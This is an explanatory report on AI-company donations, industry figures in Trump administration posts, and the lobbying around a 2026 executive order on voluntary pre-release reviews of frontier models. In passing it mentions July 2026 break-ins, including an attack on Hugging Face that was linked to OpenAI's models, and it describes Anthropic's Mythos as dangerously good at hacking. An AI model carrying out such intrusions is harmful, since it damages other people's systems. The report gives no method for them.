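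Leading the Future had said that Greg Brockman and his wife would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026, but they did not make the second donation. In February the group had told the New York Times to expect it by the end of March. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The public learned of the decision on 30 September.

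The Brockmans gave $50 million in 2025, split equally between MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future. The $25 million to Leading the Future was half of the $50 million they had promised it. Their gift to MAGA Inc. was separate from that pledge.

Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the network reflected on OpenAI and distracted people there. He had said earlier that he gave in a personal capacity, and he said in May that he didn't agree with all of the network's spending. Some OpenAI employees saw his giving as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. Ten days before his message, OpenAI had publicly stated that no outside political group spoke for it.

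In July, some OpenAI employees went further and pledged a total of more than $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given Leading the Future. The alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. His June message to staff supports the claim about pressure from inside. The break-ins can't have been the reason, because nobody at OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack until July.

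None of this money went to Trump, but it came from the same few donors and shows what they wanted from politics more clearly than a gift to MAGA Inc. does. Leading the Future focuses on AI, while a donor to MAGA Inc. might care about taxes or the border.

### The inauguration and the ballroom

In December 2024, Sam Altman, Amazon and Meta each announced a $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural committee. These gifts were much smaller than Musk's campaign spending, and companies in many industries gave similar amounts. Federal law doesn't limit how much Americans or American companies can give to an inaugural committee, but the committee must disclose its larger donors afterwards.

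No such reporting system covers donations to the ballroom that Trump is building at the White House. Schouten reported that Schwarzman had contributed but did not state the amount. NOTUS found that Sokolov had also given an undisclosed sum. The cost of the building is also uncertain. On the same day in January 2026, Singh put it at $300 million and Schouten reported that Trump had said it could reach $400 million. By August, press reports put it at $600 million.

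Singh says the ballroom's donors included large technology companies, along with cryptocurrency, energy and defence companies. He did not name any of them, so his account doesn't show whether Nvidia gave. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was with Trump in the Oval Office when the president talked about controls on AI. The public record is weakest on the ballroom, because voters can look up the Brockmans' $25 million in an FEC filing but must rely on what the White House and the donors choose to reveal about ballroom gifts.

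### What the donors said

Brockman explained his political involvement in a post on X on 31 December 2025, two days before MAGA Inc.'s filing made his gift public. He wrote that he and his wife had recently started getting involved in politics, and that he wanted to encourage innovation in the United States and "constructive dialogue" between officials and technology companies. Schouten reported that he praised the administration for its "willingness to engage directly with the AI community" and its focus on growth. In the same post, quoted by NOTUS, he said that the government must work closely with the people building AI so that the country develops it responsibly and stays competitive.

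By Brockman's account, he gave the money after Trump had set the policy, as a reward or as encouragement to continue. Donors often give this explanation, and donating for this reason is legal. Brockman did not deny that the gift was related to AI. When NOTUS asked about his giving, an OpenAI spokesperson referred the reporters to his post.

Before September 2025, Brockman's largest federal contribution was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. The Information reported that his sudden giving surprised some people close to him, according to NOTUS. He had argued for minimal regulation before, so his willingness to spend money on his views on AI may have changed more than the views themselves.

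Jadeja gave different reasons. She told NOTUS that after 30 years as a Democrat she was "really spooked" by the Biden administration's immigration policies and by its refusal to discuss the president's health. She also objected to Democrats' opposition to voter identification, and she thanked Trump for closing the border and attracting foreign investment. None of these reasons concerns AI rules, which is a good reason to be careful about labelling a donor by the shares she owns.

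She said that giving to MAGA Inc. unlocks no privileges "except sincere thank you". That may be her experience, but NOTUS reported that MAGA Inc. held several dinners with Trump in the first half of 2025 at which a seat cost $1 million or more. Jon Golinger of Public Citizen wanted to know who had paid "a million bucks for dinner", what they wanted from Trump, and whether they got it. The filings list donations but not guests, so they only partly show who paid, and they don't show what the donors wanted or got.

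Musk, Schwarzman, the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz did not respond when Reuters asked about their donations in August. Silence is normal for political donors and isn't evidence of a bargain. However, it means Brockman's post is the only detailed explanation from a major donor who works in AI.

In January 2026 the White House referred questions about the gifts to MAGA Inc., whose spokesperson said the group would have "the resources to help candidates who support President Trump's America First agenda". The spokesperson listed border security, safe streets, the economy and the cost of living as parts of that agenda, but did not mention AI or what the donors might have expected in return.

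## Which industry figures held government posts?

Rozen and Alper named four men whom Trump had brought into government from the technology industry: Elon Musk, David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios. Three of them had left their posts before the break-ins became public.

| Name | Came from | Post | In office | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | Overseer of cuts to the federal workforce | Under six months in 2025 | Left |
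| David Sacks | Craft Ventures | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | January 2025 to March 2026 | Outside adviser and co-chair of the president's science council |
| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz | Senior Policy Advisor for AI | Appointment announced December 2024, left June 2026 | Left |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI | Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | From 2025 | In office |

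Musk's job had little to do with AI rules. His White House role ended in acrimony, according to SpaceDaily, about a year before the attack on Hugging Face. His appointment is good evidence that Trump welcomed a technology executive who was also his biggest donor, but Musk held no office when the break-ins became public.

Sacks had much more to do with AI policy. His influence came from drafting policy and having access to the president, since he ran no agency and had no legal power to approve or block a model. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against industry influence in government, lists him as a co-author of the AI Action Plan. The plan was the administration's 2025 programme for removing "onerous regulation", speeding up permits for data centres and getting federal agencies to use more AI. Fortune (2025) reported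 that Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the launch event in Washington, where he shared the stage with his fellow hosts. He also helped shape Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

Krishnan had worked on products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before he joined Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in 2021, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. His appointment has the closest link to both the donations and the incidents, because the firm gave to MAGA Inc. and invested in OpenAI. But Krishnan also helped to arrange early government access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for voluntary testing, as The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported. He gave no reason for leaving, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

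Kratsios was the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump names tech titans to science advisory council* (2026), and later worked for Scale AI. Scale AI is best known for labelling the data that companies such as Google and OpenAI use to train their models, according to Axios (2025). Kratsios was therefore a former employee of an OpenAI supplier when he received the briefing on OpenAI's agents in July 2026. He also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and coordinates agencies but does not regulate companies.

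### Other officials who handled AI

By June 2026, influence over AI policy had spread to a broader group of officials, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Two of the most important, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had made their careers on Wall Street. Lutnick signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff and a veteran political strategist, helped reopen communication with Anthropic after Bessent brought up the risk that its Mythos model posed to banks.

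Two other officials, Chris Fall of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, were holding technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies in the White House thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said Cairncross and Bessent were working closely together.

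Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which advises the president on economic policy, was most likely to continue Sacks's approach. He had worked with Sacks and Krishnan to push for pre-empting state AI laws, and Axios described him as "carrying the torch" for the two men.

None of the four men Reuters named worked in the national security agencies that Bannon had also criticised, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had openly expressed disdain for Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance is a former venture capitalist. Trump nominated Jacob Helberg to lead economic diplomacy at the State Department. Helberg co-founded Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors that co-hosted the launch of the AI Action Plan.

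### The science and technology council

The largest group of technology executives with an official role sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Presidents have had similar committees since 1933. Trump created his in January 2025, with up to 24 members and places reserved for his science adviser and his AI and crypto adviser (Federal Register, 2025). He appointed the first 13 of the other members on 25 March 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). Sacks and Kratsios co-chair the council.

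FASEB's *Washington Update* lists the 13 by company. Their main businesses fall into a few groups:

- **Software, internet and AI:** Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle
- **Chips and computers:** Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Dell of Dell
- **Investment and cryptocurrency:** Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, David Friedberg, and Fred Ehrsam of Coinbase
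- **Nuclear energy:** Jacob DeWitte of Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems
- **Universities:** John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara

Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counted one university researcher on the panel. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, also found almost no university scientists. The council had 15 members, including the co-chairs, and room for nine more, so Trump could have added academics without removing any executives.

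Nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI was among the 13, and Fortune (2026) remarked on the absence of Musk and Sam Altman. But several members had a stake in OpenAI's success. Andreessen's firm had invested in it, and Oracle had an infrastructure partnership with it worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to R&D World. Google and Meta make competing models, and any new rule on testing would apply to them too. Andreessen had also given money to MAGA Inc., as had Su's company, AMD.

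Rock-Torcivia (2026) explained in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* that PCAST has no formal power to make decisions. But it is the only body of outside advisers whose job is to recommend science, technology and innovation policy to the president. Executives who run companies of this size could probably get a meeting with Trump anyway, but the council gives them an official channel for their advice, with very few independent scientists there to disagree.

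### What the law requires of officials

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, the main federal conflict-of-interest law, makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. The law also covers the interests of their spouse, their minor children, and any organisation where they are a partner or employee. Sacks remained a partner at Craft Ventures, so the firm's investments counted as well as his own.

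An official whose investment creates a conflict of interest can sell it, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. In a May 2025 ethics agreement, the nominee for US chief technology officer promised to comply with section 208. The Office of Government Ethics (2025), which oversees these rules, published the agreement.

A waiver lets an official keep an investment and still work on a related matter. The person or agency that appointed the official can grant one after finding that the investment is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. For Sacks, the White House made that decision, and it had to consult the Office of Government Ethics but did not have to follow its advice.

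Sacks was a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They face looser ethics rules than regular staff and may keep a private job and its pay. Section 208 still applies to them, so Sacks needed waivers.

Outside advisers face fewer duties because these laws cover people who work for the government. Agencies must notify new staff that the conflict laws apply to them "as an employee", and the Office of Government Ethics checks for this notice when it inspects agencies. Private citizens need no waiver to give the president advice that would make them money, and no one tracks how many days they spend giving it.

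Members of a federal advisory committee such as PCAST may count as special government employees, depending on how the government appoints them. Sacks told Bloomberg Television in March 2026 that he had "used up" his time in that category, as DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down* reported. This suggests that he now sits on the council in some other capacity, but it does not show which ethics rules apply to him there.

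### What Sacks sold and what he kept

The White House gave Sacks an ethics waiver for cryptocurrency on 5 March 2025. It covered "particular matters of general applicability" in that industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. In ethics law, that phrase usually means rules and policies for a whole industry rather than a contract or investigation involving one company. The waiver was broad, but it did not obviously let him make deals for a company he partly owned.

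Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft Ventures had already sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, including at least $85 million that belonged to Sacks personally. He kept stakes in private cryptocurrency companies, which are hard to sell quickly. The White House acknowledged that his work could affect the value of his investments, but reasoned that these stakes made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets.

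That percentage is weak reassurance when the official is very rich. If Sacks had $1 billion invested, 3.8% would be $38 million. The White House did not publish his total, and his detailed financial disclosure form was confidential.

A June 2025 memo on David Sacks's AI investments showed that he was selling his stakes in leading AI developers and large data-centre companies, including xAI and Meta, according to Axios. He also sold his Amazon stake, but he and his firm, Craft, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

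In an investigation published in late 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments among these holdings, 449 of them in companies tied to AI, according to TheWrap's summary. The newspaper also reported that Sacks had given technology executives access to the White House and pushed for policies that could bring chipmakers such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales. Gizmodo noted that the newspaper had counted 438 companies that were described as "software or hardware" businesses but were also enthusiastic about AI, so the descriptions obscured many of the links to AI. The two groups must overlap, because 449 and 438 add up to more than 708.

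The number of companies is still a poor measure of the conflict. By late 2025 many software start-ups called themselves AI companies, and a tiny stake counts as much toward the total as a huge one. The value of the stakes would be more informative, but Sacks's public filings did not disclose it.

The Revolving Door Project lists Anduril, a defence contractor, and Replit, which makes an AI tool for writing software, among Craft's investments. Companies like these could gain from wider federal use of AI. It is much less clear whether safety tests on the most advanced models would help or hurt them, because they don't compete directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. The holdings therefore raise more concern about government purchasing and chip exports than about the response to the break-ins.

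In its most serious example, the group says Sacks negotiated a deal in May 2025 for the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies, including Nvidia, while he held an investment in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The group does not give the size of that investment or say whether the waivers covered it.

### How Sacks and his critics argued about it

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the documents were "sham ethics waivers" without the rigorous analysis the public should expect. She said they were meant to let Sacks profit from his position, and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a valid waiver removes the risk of prosecution before the official acts. Her claim about their purpose is harder to establish, because the White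 House also had an ordinary reason to want an experienced investor.

Sacks said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". He later said he had sold his stakes in xAI and the chip start-up Groq to avoid conflicts, missing out on what Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI* called "massive gains". Those sales are strong evidence against the accusation that he took the job simply to get richer, but they don't show that the investments he kept were harmless.

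He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. But according to a letter that Elizabeth Warren sent to the office, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), the White House wrote in the cryptocurrency waiver only that it had consulted the office and that the final decision was its own. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director about a month before the White House issued the waiver.

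Sacks hired a defamation law firm, which sent threatening letters to the Times while the newspaper was preparing its article. He accused the newspaper of moving to a new allegation each time he disproved one, and the newspaper said it remained confident in its reporting. Other executives defended him publicly, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote "I am grateful we have him". Sacks had been accused of being too close to companies like OpenAI.

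Steve Bannon was less concerned about Sacks's investments. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he told NPR, complaining that Sacks cared only about the industry's growing dominance and ignored public safety.

### What members of Congress asked

Warren wrote to Sacks about his cryptocurrency investments in March 2025 and later said he had not replied. In May she sent the ethics office 11 questions, including whether it had supported the waiver, how much Sacks's investments were worth and whether he had bought anything new. She also cited a report that he was co-hosting a dinner that night for a Trump-aligned super PAC, at $1.5 million a person. If the report was correct, an official with power over an industry's rules was helping to collect political donations from that industry. That would connect the appointments to the industry's money more directly than anything in his investment filings.

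In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), they calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on 25 July if he had worked every weekday since the inauguration. The White House said that only the days on which he did the job counted, and Craft Ventures said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the 130-day limit.

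Sacks could have spent half his weekdays in Washington without exceeding the 130-day limit, but only just. A year has about 260 weekdays, so working half of them for the government would use up all 130 days. Under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial government work counts, wherever the person is, so a few additional working calls each week from California would have put him over the limit.

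The lawmakers asked for a list of Sacks's working days by 1 October 2025, and for the name of the person counting them. On 26 March 2026, about 14 months after he started, Sacks announced that his time in the post had run out. An administration official told The Daily Signal that he had not served the 130 days consecutively. Without the list, nobody outside the White House can check whether he kept to the 130-day limit.

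### Whether the government needs people from the industry

The best reason to appoint people like Sacks and Krishnan is that they know how AI companies work. An official who has never built or funded a technology product may not know which claims to doubt or which rules a company could easily evade. Axios reported in June 2026 that the planned departure of Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

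Most people with this experience also have shares, former colleagues or a job to return to in the industry. A government that excluded all of them would have to choose from a small group of academics and career officials. Part-time service also lets a president bring in somebody quickly. In December 2024 Sacks wrote that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge". Press reports said he did not want a full-time post that would require formal confirmation.

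The main objection to this arrangement is that Sacks spent part of each week advising on policy for companies like the ones he invested in. At a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, he said it was an honour "to have a foot in each one of these worlds", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025). He meant it as a point in his favour, but his critics would say that it describes a conflict of interest.

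Officials may also make decisions to please a future employer. The accounts of Krishnan's departure contain no sign that he did, and he planned to set up an outside institution to work on AI policy. Sacks did not need a new employer because he had never left Craft.

A shared outlook is harder to regulate than investments or future jobs. People who have spent their careers funding start-ups often sincerely believe that rules protect large companies and slow down useful products. Conflict-of-interest laws do not cover beliefs, and they probably shouldn't. A president can still balance these beliefs by hiring people who disagree, including specialists in how AI systems fail, but the first appointments to PCAST suggest that Trump made little effort to do so.

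### What the departures mean for the critics' argument

Of the four men Reuters named, only Kratsios was still in office when the White House had to respond to the break-ins. This weakens any claim that industry insiders in government decided the response. Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross all had important roles in AI policy by then, and the officials who remained had already shown they would take a leading company's products off the market.

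The timing can also support the critics. Trump's order on voluntary testing and the export controls on Anthropic both came after Sacks left office, as we would expect if he had been holding the government back. But Anthropic's Mythos also came out that spring, and its hacking ability alarmed officials who had previously seen little reason to act. Sacks's departure and Mythos's release came within a few months of each other, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more.

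Sacks remained involved after leaving his post. He attended official briefings on the testing order in May, according to Kahn, and then lobbied Trump against it. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, and quoted him as saying of fears about the technology, "I think this is becoming a panic." The critics may have a better case about this period than about his time in office, when he at least had to sell some investments, obtain waivers and limit the number of days he worked.

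A company filing in Utah lists two senior executives at Craft Ventures, David Sacks' venture capital firm, as directors of Innovation Council Action (Hashim, 2026, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*). Innovation Council Action is a political group that wants to remove "red tape" from American AI. Its third director appears to be a political consultant close to Vance. The filing doesn't list Sacks as a director.

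## Did technology executives change the order on testing AI models?

Trump was due to sign Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026, setting up voluntary government reviews of AI models. He called off the signing that day after David Sacks phoned him with objections, and signed a nearly identical text twelve days later. This is the best-documented case of technology figures affecting his AI policy. The lobbying delayed the order and very probably cut the longest review period from 90 days to 30. But the draft Trump declined to sign had already made the reviews voluntary.

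### From Mythos to the May draft

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The company first gave access to a small group of businesses so they could repair their systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, those businesses reportedly found thousands of flaws. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was also testing the model.

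Until then the administration had avoided talking about AI safety and had removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute. Shivaram (2026), in *Trump cancels AI executive order signing*, explained on NPR that this changed within weeks. Officials worried about attacks on banks, and Trump told Fox News that AI should be regulated.

Officials disagreed about how strict to be. In early May they were working on several drafts, and some officials wanted to make reviews a condition of government contracts, according to *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that companies should release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (*White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, Claims Journal,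 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, so Hassett seemed to be describing compulsory licensing.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on X the same day, writing that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). She didn't name Hassett, but Kahn called her post a rebuke. Two days later, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the order would not require government approval of new models. That was almost two weeks before Sacks called Trump, so the call cannot be the reason the draft was voluntary.

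Companies may still have influenced that choice earlier. The Office of the National Cyber Director began working with them at the end of April. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording and told officials what they would not accept, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. Government lawyers asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the order did not go through the usual review by other agencies. Consulting companies about a scheme that depends on their cooperation is normal, but doing so in secret while leaving out much of the government is harder to defend.

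Agencies were also fighting over who would run the tests. The Commerce Department already had voluntary testing agreements with the main developers, but the intelligence agencies wanted a larger role. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the dispute a "knife fight". The intelligence agencies had a reasonable argument, because Commerce's testers did not necessarily have access to classified information.

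One source in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) said some in the industry had sided with the intelligence agencies. By Tuesday 19 May, when the White House briefed companies on the order, the NSA had the final say over which models counted as covered frontier models.

Gizmodo later published the full draft in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to selected partners. A senior White House official said the companies had all agreed to follow the voluntary plan, according to The Daily Beast.

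### What happened on 21 May

Early that week, officials who had worked on the order, including Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, briefed Sacks, by then an outside adviser. He told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter review period, according to a Washington Post article reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026).

On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. That night Sacks began to object that the voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it", a senior White House official told Cai and colleagues. The White House cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

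Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He also said the order "could have been a blocker".

Press accounts differ on what part Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg played. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post wrote that calls with all three helped persuade him not to sign. But one of the newspaper's sources said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had postponed the signing. The same source said Trump then told his staff that the order could not go forward.

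Musk denied influencing the decision. "This is false," he wrote, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign and that he, Musk, still didn't know what was in the order. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Meta likewise said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. These denials fit the Post's more detailed timeline but are harder to reconcile with the three Post sources who said that the technology leaders, including Musk, had warned Trump about the vetting system. Musk and Zuckerberg may have reinforced a decision that Trump had already made, but the evidence that they caused it is weak.

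The evidence on Sacks is better. Several news organisations reported his intervention, and he later wrote publicly about taking part in discussions of the order. But most of the evidence also comes from anonymous officials, some of whom had just seen weeks of work fail and had a motive to blame an outsider. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

The postponement may have had other causes. Four people told Cai and colleagues that it was partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send less senior people. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some later articles attributed the "doomers" remark to Sacks, but Axios did not name the speaker.

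### What changed before Trump signed

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross revived the order with help from the industry, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models were becoming more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry supported a 30-day review period.

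The draft and the signed order, as the Federal Register printed it, compare as follows:

| Provision | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Longest government access before release to trusted partners | 90 days | 30 days |
| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Departments that design the tests and reviews | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security | The same |
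| Who decides whether a model is covered | Director of the NSA | The same |
| Commerce Department's role | Officials consult the director of its standards agency | Officials consult the Commerce Secretary, through that director |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing | The same wording |
| Deadline for the tests and the review framework | 60 days after signing | The same |

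The other differences are small changes of wording. Davis Wright Tremaine considered the length of access the only substantive change. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, also noted the mention of the Commerce Secretary. That may have given the department slightly more standing, but it still only had to be consulted. Later that month the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that Commerce's testing centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports were right, Commerce had lost more influence since the signing.

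A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with securing the shorter period and also a voluntary system when others were pushing for a mandatory one. The article also reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the wording against licensing. Both provisions were already in the May draft, so the call of 21 May did not produce them. Sacks and Baasch may have won them earlier in the drafting, or kept them when others tried to take them out.

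In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks also said there was an agreement that the order would cover only models that were a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", like Mythos, and not routine updates. The order contains no such limit, so if officials did make that promise, companies would have to trust them to keep it.

Opinions differ on how much the 60-day cut matters. Sacks called it a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the signed order only a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

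Cooksey is right that the legal text of both versions sets only a maximum period. Sacks has a point about how the reviews would work in practice, because a company that wants good relations with the White House may feel it has to offer the full period. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, a laboratory that waited 90 days could fall well behind rivals that did not.

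The delay had little effect on the July incidents. If Trump had signed on 21 May, the review framework would have been due on 20 July instead of 1 August. The attack on Hugging Face was over before either date, and the order did not cover companies' internal tests anyway. The delay did briefly hold up foreign policy. According to WIRED, Bessent had been waiting for an agreed domestic policy before exploring a similar arrangement with China.

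### Were Sacks's objections reasonable?

Sacks accepted that the concern about Mythos was legitimate and that the country needed better defences. But he said on his podcast in May that requiring approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. He thought the greater danger was that Chinese and other developers would have models with advanced hacking abilities within six months, Tech Policy Press reported. He wanted to respond by strengthening American computer systems, which was what most of the order was about, so he mainly objected to the one section on reviewing models.

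He told Trump that the reviews could slow down even small updates, according to officials who spoke to the Washington Post. The drafters replied that companies would share models "up to" 90 days in advance and that the reviews would not delay minor updates. Their reply matched the draft's text, but the draft did not define a minor update. The test for which models the order covered would also be secret, so a company could not have worked out for itself whether an update was exempt.

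The June export controls against Anthropic gave some support to Sacks's fear of informal licensing, as did an earlier White House decision, reported by Kahn, to stop Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. But officials did not need the order for either step, and without it they would have had the same powers and even fewer written procedures. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who favoured the order, argued in May that stopping it would leave the government to get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

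Sacks also warned that a later administration could abuse the system or make it compulsory. White House officials answered that the order would not bind future administrations. That is true, but a later president would still inherit a working test, trained staff and companies used to handing over their models, which would make compulsory reviews easier to introduce. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one. But only Congress could set up a general licensing system, and it could do so whether or not Trump had signed an order.

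People who wanted more regulation had the opposite complaint. Senator Bernie Sanders said the signed order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally shares Sacks's dislike of regulation, called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". Thierer evidently did not think the technology industry had got its way.

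### How much influence did the industry have?

The change in the review period is the clearest sign of influence. Industry officials had asked for 14 days and Sacks had also asked for a shorter period, but the drafters kept it at 90 days. After Sacks went directly to the president, the period was cut to 30 days, which Fortune (2026) noted was shorter than some in the industry had expected. Few people can reach a president on the morning of a signing and persuade him to cancel it. The parents, pastors and local officials who worried about AI had no comparable access.

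WIRED reported that Trump signed the order once he felt it had enough industry support. If that is accurate, the companies' agreement was close to a condition for signing. That would have been somewhat sensible, because a voluntary scheme fails if no companies take part, but it would also have given the companies under review a strong say in how long the reviews could last.

Companies took different positions on the order. Before Trump cancelled the ceremony, OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had said publicly the week before that the company believed in working with the government on safety. Anthropic called the signed order "an important step". Press accounts do not identify the companies that asked for 14 days, and a company could support the order and still want a shorter review.

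Trump's advisers were divided too, and those from the industry took different sides. Politico's sources described three groups. Sacks wanted a light approach, Wiles and Bessent wanted the voluntary reviews, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Michael had been a prominent figure in Silicon Valley. Kratsios, who had worked for an AI company, helped draft the order that Sacks opposed.

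Semafor reported that Musk and others had succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The council was split. Hassett had proposed a process similar to drug approval, while Baasch was working against compulsory licensing. Industry lobbying probably worked because it strengthened one side of an argument officials were already having. Trump was also receptive. His explanation about China matched what Sacks had told him, but he gave much the same reason in July when a reporter asked about controls, so the idea may not have come from Sacks.

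The lobbying also does not closely match donations. Musk was Trump's biggest donor, but his part in the postponement is disputed. The Washington Post described Sacks as a key donor without giving an amount. Meta had given to Trump's inaugural committee, but the accounts of the calls do not mention a personal donation by Zuckerberg. Greg Brockman was a major donor to MAGA Inc., yet his company, OpenAI, supported the order that Trump refused to sign on 21 May.

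## Do donations and appointments explain the administration's AI policy?

Donations and appointments probably made the White House more receptive to AI companies and brought in officials who shared their dislike of regulation. No public evidence shows that Trump or his staff traded a decision for money. The administration tried to stop states from regulating AI, as much of the industry wanted, but in June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market and delayed OpenAI's flagship model.

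### Four kinds of influence

Critics who blame the industry's ties could mean any of four things, and each would need different evidence.

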